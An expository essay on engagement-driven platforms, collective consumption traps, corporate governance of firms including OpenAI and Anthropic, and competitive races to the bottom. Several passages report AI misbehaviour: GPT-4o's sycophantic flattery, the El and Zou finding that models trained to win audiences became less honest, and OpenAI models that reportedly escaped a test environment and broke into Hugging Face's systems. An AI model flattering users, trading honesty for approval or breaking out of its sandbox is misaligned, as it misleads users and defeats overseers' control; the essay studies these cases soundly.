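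When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences, the top ten contained less anger and hostility. However, nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be more pleasant for them without being fairer to the other side. In a further test, the researchers broke ties between tweets a user rated equally by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

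The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and the reordering drew on only about twenty tweets per person. The effects on readers' feelings may also fade. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. But those experiments changed only some users' feeds, so they could not show how ranking affects what everyone writes.

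### Paying people to leave Facebook

Another way to find out whether people benefit from a service is to pay some of them to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers then paid a random subset to deactivate and checked that those users did.

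People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time with family and friends, though they also watched more television alone. They reported higher well-being and held less polarised political views, but they knew less about the news. They used Facebook less after the experiment ended, which suggests that their earlier use did not simply reflect how much they valued it.

*Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, in Chicago Policy Review, reports that the amount people asked to be paid to stay off Facebook fell by 14 per cent after four weeks without it. This suggests that they had overestimated how much they would miss it, or that they had partly lost the habit. Allcott and colleagues still concluded that Facebook generates substantial consumer surplus, because most of the original amount remained.

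### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

The people Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook did so while most of their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked what users would want if everyone around them left too, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023, first on TikTok and then on Instagram.

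The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then said how much they would need if the other participating students at their college had also agreed to leave for money. Finally, they chose whether all participating students, including themselves, should have to leave, and said how much they would pay or need to receive for that to happen. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a college, so the answers could have real consequences.

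The table shows the average answers of students who used each platform. A negative payment means that they would pay.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would thus want to be paid $55 to quit TikTok alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by comparing three situations. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, using TikTok along with everybody else is worth −$24 on average. Quitting alone would cost the student another $55, so being the only person without TikTok must be worth about −$79. It is rational to use TikTok, because −$24 is better than −$79, but the student would still prefer that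 it did not exist.

People's continued use of a product doesn't show that it benefits them if other people's use makes it worse to be without it. The common inference from use to benefit therefore works for bread but not for TikTok. Other people's use of TikTok makes it worse to be without the app, and the company can take credit for relieving a problem it helped to create. Most estimates of consumer surplus, including those for the 74 companies from Walmart to Philip Morris, hold other people's purchases fixed. For a product like TikTok, this method would give a benefit of $55, even though the students report a loss of $24.

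The trap does not depend on impulsive behaviour, so a perfectly disciplined user can be caught in it. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that when students were asked why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist, their most common answer was fear of missing out. People who do not use TikTok seem to dislike it even more. The same paper reports that, with non-users included, the average student would pay $43 to have it deactivated across campus.

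Companies can also profit by making life worse for people who don't buy their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android phones in green ones. The green bubbles don't improve the iPhone, but they may persuade a teenager to buy one to avoid being the odd one out.

The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones. Students valued map apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed clearly positive. Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. On average, they gave it about a 45 per cent chance in the Instagram experiment, and those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to leave.

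The sample is a more serious limitation. The participants were college students, and only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who are willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than other users. The experiment is strong evidence that such traps exist, but we cannot infer that TikTok makes the average user worse off.

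### Flattery in AI assistants

AI assistants can learn to please users in ways that do not help them. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and, more worryingly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

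OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more flattering. During training, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that this reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

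Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will hold back a model with bad behaviour even if the measurements look good.

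In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for the update's flattery. A user who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy being told the idea is brave and press thumbs-up months before finding out whether quitting was wise. OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly that the episode cannot show whether flattery would have kept people coming back.

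How a company makes money from an assistant affects how much it gains from long conversations. If it charges a fixed monthly fee, it pays for the computing behind every extra message and gains only if the user renews. If it sells advertising, a longer conversation can bring in more money directly, as a longer session does on TikTok.

### Training models to win an audience

Companies can also use AI models to compete for other people's attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict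 what the audience thought of both messages.

The trained models usually won more of the audience than the originals, but most also became less honest, despite instructions to stick to the facts. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the second kind of training.

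| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

El and Zou's most striking result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent after training, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate. Problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both kinds of training and five kinds of problem.

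The audience was artificial, but real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. A bigger weakness is that El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Further training of any kind might have caused some of the change, and they could have measured how much by also training a model on randomly chosen messages. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that competition for an audience produces dishonesty, and most of the effects it found were small.

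### Do dissatisfied users leave?

Defenders of these companies can reply that users will leave a service that annoys them. A company that cares about next year's profit therefore has reason to look beyond clicks, by surveying users and tracking how many still use the service months later.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model gives this reply some support. The problem was easy to see, and the company acted within days. Return visits should also be a better guide to what users value than session length. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep watching on impulse but decide whether to open the app after deliberation. Milli and colleagues cite a recommendation system that uses the timing of people's return visits to infer what they value on reflection.

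But the threat of leaving protects users only weakly. In the model, users stay away only when a visit would do them more harm than good. A company that maximises session length will therefore extend the visit until the user has watched 15 videos and gained nothing overall. In a collective trap, users do not leave even then. The average student in the TikTok experiment would keep using the app, so a company that tracked retention would conclude that the student was satisfied.

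Milli and colleagues predicted that tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking system would leave people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the most recent tweets would, because platforms test their ranking systems partly by whether users come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, and anger rose most.

Relying on what users say they want has problems too. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe these stated preferences, because few people fill in surveys or press buttons such as "do not recommend", while everyone leaves a record of clicks. They also say the assumption that following stated preferences improves outcomes is largely untested. Their own reordering of tweets is encouraging, but nobody used the reordered feed, so we don't know whether people would have been better off or would have come back. A thumbs-up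 on a chatbot's answer is also a stated preference, and when OpenAI gave more weight to what users said they liked, its chatbot flattered them.

### Addictive design in court

American courts considered addictive design in 2026, mainly in cases about harm to children. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said the companies' services had hooked her as a minor and caused depression and suicidal thoughts. TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* reports that the jury held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the $6 million award. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

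In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta and Google appealed in July. Google argues that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. The sum is trivial for companies of this size, but the case was a test for more than 1,600 other plaintiffs.

School districts have sued as well, to recover what they say they spent on pupils' mental health. The first of about 1,200 such cases came from a small district in Kentucky. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled it in May for a combined $27 million, without admitting liability or agreeing to change their platforms, according to OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict*.

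The largest outcome came in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. The states had accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children, and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The agreement ended a federal trial in its second week, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), so the payment equals about a month's revenue. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too lenient.

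Unlike the school district's settlement, this one requires changes to the product. Meta agreed to set a hard daily cap on children's time on Facebook and Instagram and to interrupt their sessions with pauses. It will also stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit features that invite social comparison, such as like counts. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would support using pauses for content that is hard to stop watching, because they give a child a chance to act on considered preferences rather than impulse. The cap applies only to Meta's apps, so a teenager who reaches it on Instagram can still open TikTok.

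## Can a company be given a different goal?

Meta agreed to limit children's time on its apps only after 47 states pressed claims against it. A company that aimed at something besides profit might have set such limits without that pressure. Some reformers therefore try to change the company rather than the market's rules, through its managers' pay, its legal charter or its owners' rights.

### Friedman's argument and the assumption behind it

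The economist Milton Friedman argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, within the law and ordinary ethics. In his view, managers work for the shareholders, so a manager who gives $1 million of the company's money to a good cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax, without having been elected to do either. If the company paid the $1 million to the shareholders instead, each could choose which cause to support, if any.

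This argument assumes that shareholders can do as much good with the money as the company can. That is plausible for a donation to an opera house. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reply that some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to undo. Suppose a factory saves $1 million by tipping chemicals into a river, and cleaning the river would cost $20 million. The extra $1 million that shareholders receive would not cover the cleanup. If they care about the river, they would rather the factory had never polluted it.

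Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, including shareholders' concern for other people, rather than the market value of their shares. This goal is still narrower than everyone's welfare. For example, it gives no weight to the welfare of people abroad if the shareholders don't care about them.

### What shareholders say they want

Hart and Zingales's proposal would change little if shareholders cared only about money. Ericson, in *What Do Shareholders Want?*, tested this for consumer surplus. The study starts from a formula for how many dollars of profit a person would give up for $1 of consumer surplus:

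λ = (γ + θ) ÷ (α + θ)

Here α is the fraction of the company the person owns, γ is the fraction of the consumer surplus they receive, and θ is how much they value a dollar that goes to someone else. The richest tenth of Americans own about 71 per cent of shares and account for about 22 per cent of consumption. If they were entirely selfish, λ would be 0.22 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.31. It would be above zero because they would gain from lower prices as customers. A little altruism can raise λ a lot. Someone who owns a thousandth of all American shares, consumes almost nothing and values a stranger's dollar at 20 cents has a λ of 0.995.

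Companies can also help customers more cheaply than a charity could. Suppose a studio sells 50,000 copies of a computer game at the most profitable price, $5, and extra copies cost nothing to make. If it charges $4.90 instead, it sells 51,000 and its revenue falls by $100, from $250,000 to $249,900, while buyers gain about $5,050. Ericson calculated the same trade-off for a typical grocery chain, ignoring fixed costs and any reaction from rivals.

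| Value placed on $1 of consumer surplus | Change in prices | Change in profit | Consumers' gain per $1 of lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | −1% | −0.01% | $200 |
| $0.10 | −10% | −1% | $20 |
| $0.25 | −22% | −6.5% | $8 |

In 2023 Ericson asked 436 Americans how they would vote, as shareholders, on whether a company should maximise profit or give up $1 million of it to benefit consumers by varying amounts. Only 7 per cent always voted for profit. The median person valued $1 of consumer surplus as much as $0.44 of profit. Stockowners put a similar weight on the environment.

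The answers cost participants nothing, but Ericson points out that a real vote also costs a small shareholder almost nothing. The choice of sample matters more. The median was $0.27 among people who owned shares, but only $0.08 and $0.10 in two less representative samples with more shareholders. Since rich people own most shares, a vote that counted shares instead of people might give a lower figure than the survey's headline result. Even so, the table shows that a weight of a few cents would benefit consumers a lot. The median participant expected a shareholder vote to produce a weight of only $0.02.

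### Voting or selling

Shareholders who dislike what a company does can vote for a change or sell their shares. Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compared the two in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Suppose a cleaner process would cost a company $10 million and spare its neighbours $30 million of harm. Maria owns a millionth of the company and values a dollar for a stranger as much as a cent for herself. The cleaner process would cost her $10, but she would value the neighbours' gain at $300,000 and the other shareholders' loss at about $100,000. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote for the cleaner process.

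If Maria sells her shares instead, somebody who cares less about the neighbours buys them, and the pollution continues. Selling pressures the company only if enough owners sell to lower the share price and make raising money expensive. But a lower price attracts other buyers, which undoes much of the effect. Broccardo and colleagues found that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most shareholders are even slightly altruistic, while selling generally does not. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that selling by ethical investors has raised companies' cost of capital too little to affect their decisions.

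In the model, shareholders' votes bind the company. In the United States most shareholder proposals are only advisory, so the board can ignore them. Shareholders' enforceable power is to replace directors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of Exxon, won three seats on the oil company's board with the support of large index funds, but it argued mainly that Exxon's strategy was bad for returns. Most people own shares through such funds, which usually vote on their behalf and may not know what their investors want. Ericson notes that BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, have been exploring ways to let investors choose how their shares are voted.

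Takeovers are a further problem, which Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. Suppose shareholders vote to stop polluting, and a bidder who plans to start again offers them more than their shares are worth. Maria knows her few shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she may as well take the money. If everyone reasons as she does, the bidder gets the company, although most of its shareholders voted against pollution.

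### Promises, ratings and bonuses

In 2019 the chief executives of 181 large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business association, committing themselves to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that such commitments change little. They asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said that its board had. Chief executives normally take major changes of policy to the board, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that most did not regard the statement as one. (They might also have believed that their companies already behaved this way.)

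Nobody outside the company can enforce such a statement. Directors depend on shareholders for their seats and often receive part of their pay in shares, so Bebchuk and Tallarita see no reason for them to favour anyone else. With Kobi Kastiel, they examined more than 100 private-equity takeovers in states whose laws let directors consider employees and communities when they sell a company. Directors and executives bargained for higher prices for shareholders and often benefits for themselves, but rarely obtained protection for employees against dismissal. This is the stronger evidence, because it shows what directors did when the law let them do otherwise.

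A board can go further and pay its executives for social results. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that slightly more than half of the 100 largest listed American companies did so around 2020. Where companies disclosed the figure, social targets typically determined only 1.5 to 3 per cent of the chief executive's pay. The board sets the targets, judges whether executives have met them and can change them the following year.

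Larger bonuses would need better measures. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, compared with more than 0.9 for the main credit ratings. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same thing differently. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. The same conduct could therefore earn an executive a bonus under one agency's ratings but not under another's.

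In *Misaligned agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) offer a kinder explanation for small social bonuses. In their model, as in Baker's, a manager games a poor measure if the reward for it is large. The owner can do better by hiring a manager who cares more about the badly measured goal than the owner does, and then offering that manager a strong incentive for the well-measured one. For example, a product manager who loves quality and earns a bonus for cutting costs may strike a better balance than one who earns bonuses for both. So a company with a strong social culture and purely financial bonuses may be sincere, but a company that was only pretending would look much the same to outsiders.

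In *Caring or Pretending to Care?* (2022), Michele Fioretti tested whether a company gave more to charity than was profitable. The company runs online auctions of celebrities' belongings, such as footballers' shirts, and gives part of the price to charity. Buyers bid more when a larger share goes to charity, so some giving is profitable. Fioretti estimated how much more they bid, worked out the most profitable amount to give, and found that the company gave more than that. Its extra giving raised welfare substantially. This is good evidence that a for-profit company can pursue another goal while giving up some profit, but it is an unusually easy case because the company's social spending is a sum of money that anyone can check.

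### Charters and owners

A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has allowed the form since 2013. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated purpose. The law protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose, but does little to force them to. Only shareholders, not the people the company is supposed to benefit, can sue over how directors strike this balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company, or $2 million of shares in a listed company if that is less.

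The French food company Danone adopted a similar legal status in June 2020, with more than 99 per cent of shareholders' votes in favour. Its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. Nine months later, the board removed him after investment funds complained about the company's weak share price. Danone kept its new status, but shareholders who approve a social mission when it costs them little may still lose patience when returns fall.

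Foundation ownership deals with this by giving control to a body that cannot sell its stake for private gain. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about three quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish companies with such owners borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than others. This suggests that they are more patient, which helps with the short-termism in Stein's model, but it doesn't show that they care more about customers or neighbours. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the market for obesity drugs, the foundation used its votes to replace much of the company's board in order to improve the business.

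A public official can sometimes enforce a foundation's purpose. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, went to court to protect the town where Hershey has its factories, and the trust abandoned the sale.

### OpenAI's nonprofit owner

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic combine several of these instruments. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As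 Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had full legal authority, but the company could not operate without its staff and its investors' money.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the corporation but keeps the sole power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the change, and they obtained concessions that go well beyond what benefit-corporation law requires.

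Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity. A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even if the company's own risk limits permit it. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of mission or control, and either side can take disputes to a San Francisco court.

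According to the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays to models and had met no resistance. His testimony counts against the view of Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

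A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The safety committee can veto only what it knows about, and Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, has its own staff.

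The two boards also overlap. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical review, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, all except Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. These nine owe a duty to the mission as foundation directors but must also weigh investors' returns as company directors. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a share listing in June 2026. A listing would add public shareholders to those investors.

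### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has always been a for-profit company. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust could originally elect one of five directors, rising to a majority over time. It now elects four of seven.

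Before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, ordinary shareholders elected two of the other three directors and investors with preferred shares elected the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The listing gave the seven founders a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so they can now choose all three. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9 per cent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that its main business partners hold shares with no general voting rights. These partners include Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company.

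Investors therefore cannot remove Anthropic's leaders the way they helped remove Danone's. But under the same rule, the founders could outvote altruistic shareholders, even if most of the public investors voted for safer conduct at some cost to profit, as Hart and Zingales would like. The company's goal then depends on what a few people want.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust's share has no expiry date.

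The trust is the main check on the founders, and its independence is uncertain. Existing trustees choose new ones, but the founders helped select the first. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character. He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as California's supervises OpenAI's.

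Anthropic still needs revenue, even with the trust and the founders' votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing, with about $71 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The founders also have a personal interest in the share price. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, although each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake.

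Rivals limit what the founders can do with their control. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow the development of its most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too.

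## When must the rules change for every competitor at once?

Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down alone is one case of a general argument about competition. People who make the argument say that where harm is profitable, unilateral restraint fails because competitors take the restrained company's place, so only a system-level change will work. They need four premises:

1. A company earns more by doing the harmful thing, whatever its competitors do.
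2. Companies that hold back lose ground to companies that don't.
3. The people who run companies do not care enough about the harm to hold back anyway.
4. A rule can reach every competitor that matters, and somebody can check who is breaking it.

Each premise holds in some markets and fails in others.

### A game with two firms

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and each can either take care or cut corners, for example by skipping safety tests. The table shows their profits.

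| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
| A cuts corners | A 14, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

Each firm that cuts corners also does 6 of harm to outsiders.

If B takes care, A earns 14 by cutting corners and 10 by taking care. If B cuts corners, A earns 7 by doing the same and 4 by taking care. Cutting corners is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it pays better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each by taking care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Stein's founder faces. Total profits minus harm are 14 − 12 = 2, compared with 20 if both took care.

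Now suppose the government charges each firm 5 for cutting corners. A firm that cuts corners alone keeps 9, which is less than 10. A firm that cuts corners alongside its rival keeps 2, which is less than 4. Taking care is now dominant, both firms earn 10, and neither ever pays the charge. Any charge above 4 has this effect, because 4 is the most a firm can gain by cutting corners. With a charge of 3.5, one firm would cut corners and the other would take care. With a charge of 2, both would carry on as before and earn 5 each. (How large a charge should be in a real market depends on the harm, which is harder to find out.)

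If A takes care on its own, its profit drops from 7 to 4 and B's doubles to 14. This still prevents half of the harm. But A earns less every year, and B can spend its extra profit on taking A's remaining customers. If B's harm grows with its sales, outsiders may end up no better off.

The charge raises both firms' profits because cutting corners mostly takes customers from the rival. Suppose instead that cutting corners saved so much money that each firm earned 12 when both did it. A charge high enough to stop them would lower each firm's profit from 12 to 10, and they would lobby against it. Coal power companies are in this position when a government makes them clean their smoke.

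American cigarette makers were closer to the original game in 1971, when a ban on their television advertisements took effect. Much of the advertising had only moved smokers between brands, so the companies saved money and their profits rose. The ban also ended the free airtime that broadcasters had been giving anti-smoking messages, so the industry's gain from the rule is poor evidence that the rule helped anyone else. The same is true of other industries and rules.

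### Selection and lock-in

Careful companies can also disappear without anyone deciding to cut corners. Suppose that, out of habit, a tenth of an industry cuts corners and the rest takes care. All the companies reinvest their profits, which lets the corner-cutters grow by 14 per cent a year and the careful ones by 4 per cent. After 24 years the corner-cutters make up half of the industry, although no company has changed its behaviour.

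Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, used a computer simulation to study whether people's own motives can stop this process. The simulation has 100 agents, who could be scientists competing to publish papers. Each has a way of working, which Braganza calls a practice and represents by an angle θ. An agent's results are

result on the proxy = effort × cos θ

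result for the goal = effort × cos(γ − θ)

where γ is the angle between the proxy and the goal, much like the angle in Baker's model of the salesperson. At θ = 0 a practice is aimed entirely at the proxy, and at θ = γ it is aimed entirely at the goal. Effort costs an agent of average talent its square divided by 10. The table shows what such an agent needs to score 9 on the proxy when γ is 45 degrees, the value in Braganza's main runs.

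| Practice aimed at | Effort needed | Cost of effort | Result for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (θ = 45°) | 12.7 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Halfway between (θ = 22.5°) | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| The proxy (θ = 0°) | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 |

An agent devoted to the goal bears twice the cost for the same score. Each round, agents adjust their effort. Those who score below a threshold count as losers and risk dropping out. A newcomer replaces each agent that drops out and copies a winner's practice, with small errors. The intensity of competition is the share of agents who count as losers.

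When Braganza's agents cared only about winning, their practices drifted towards the proxy, and more intense competition made them drift faster. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath had found the same drift in an earlier simulation of science, where it continued until research methods were as bad as they could be. But when Braganza's agents also cared moderately about the goal, the drift stopped partway. An agent whose practice did very little for the goal could score with less effort, but it no longer cared enough about the work to make the effort needed to win.

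Where the drift stopped depended on how good the proxy was and how much the agents cared about the goal, while competition mainly affected how quickly the drift reached that point. Braganza calls this state lock-in. The system is stable even though its members value the goal and know they are serving it badly. He suggests that lock-in describes researchers who keep judging work by the prestige of its journal although they dislike doing so, and perhaps the world's slow response to climate change.

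Some competition was useful, because agents made little effort when there was too little of it and many gave up when there was too much. Over 100 rounds, without personal motives, agents advanced the goal most when about 60 per cent of them were losers. Over 10,000 rounds, with moderate personal motives, the best share of losers was about 20 per cent.

The simulation therefore supports the premise that restraint puts competitors at a disadvantage, but it also suggests that good intentions make some difference. They may protect companies less than they protect scientists, because Braganza's agents drop out only when they score badly, whereas a board can dismiss a chief executive for caring about the wrong thing, as some investors wanted at Danone. Braganza did not fit the simulation to data from any industry. His most robust remedy is to improve the proxy, and a charge for harm does this by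 making profit a better guide to welfare.

### Moloch and a little less selfishness

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors pursuing one thing can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Once some do so, the others have to follow, and eventually everybody has lost what they sacrificed. Alexander personifies this system as Moloch, a demon from an Allen Ginsberg poem. In a passage that Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he explains that treating the system as a person makes it obvious how little it resembles one, since nobody is in charge and everybody may hate the result.

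Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have kept such traps from destroying everything people value, and that technology will weaken all three. A reply on the blog Nintil objects that he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that people who were only 95 per cent selfish would behave quite differently.

The two-firm game shows when that would be enough. A firm that weighted outsiders' losses at 5 per cent of its own would count 6 of harm as 0.3, so it would still cut corners to gain 4. If the harm were 100, the firm would count it as 5 and take care. A little goodwill can prevent huge harms that earn a company very little, which is also why Broccardo and colleagues expect slightly altruistic shareholders to vote against pollution. It is much weaker against the many harms that are only somewhat larger than the profit they bring. Goodwill also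 doesn't raise the careful firm's profits, so selection can still remove that firm.

### Does competing make people behave worse?

A stronger version of the argument is that competition also erodes people's morals. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked people to choose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 46 per cent accepted €10 to let their mouse die. When a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and a deal meant the mouse died, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76 per cent.

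Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the difference but traced it to repetition. The traders had many rounds to agree a deal, while people deciding alone chose only once. When people deciding alone also chose repeatedly, the difference largely went away.

One way to settle such disputes is to run many different experiments at once. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. Each design compared a competitive situation with a non-competitive one. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus by reporting more than a stranger. In another, people competed at positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

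On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. If moral behaviour followed a bell curve, a typical person in the competitive groups would rank at about the 47th percentile of the other groups. The effect was small, and results differed greatly between designs. Seven or eight designs, depending on the method of analysis, gave at least suggestive evidence of harm, and two gave at least suggestive evidence of benefit. In the half of the designs that other teams rated most highly, Huber and colleagues found no clear effect.

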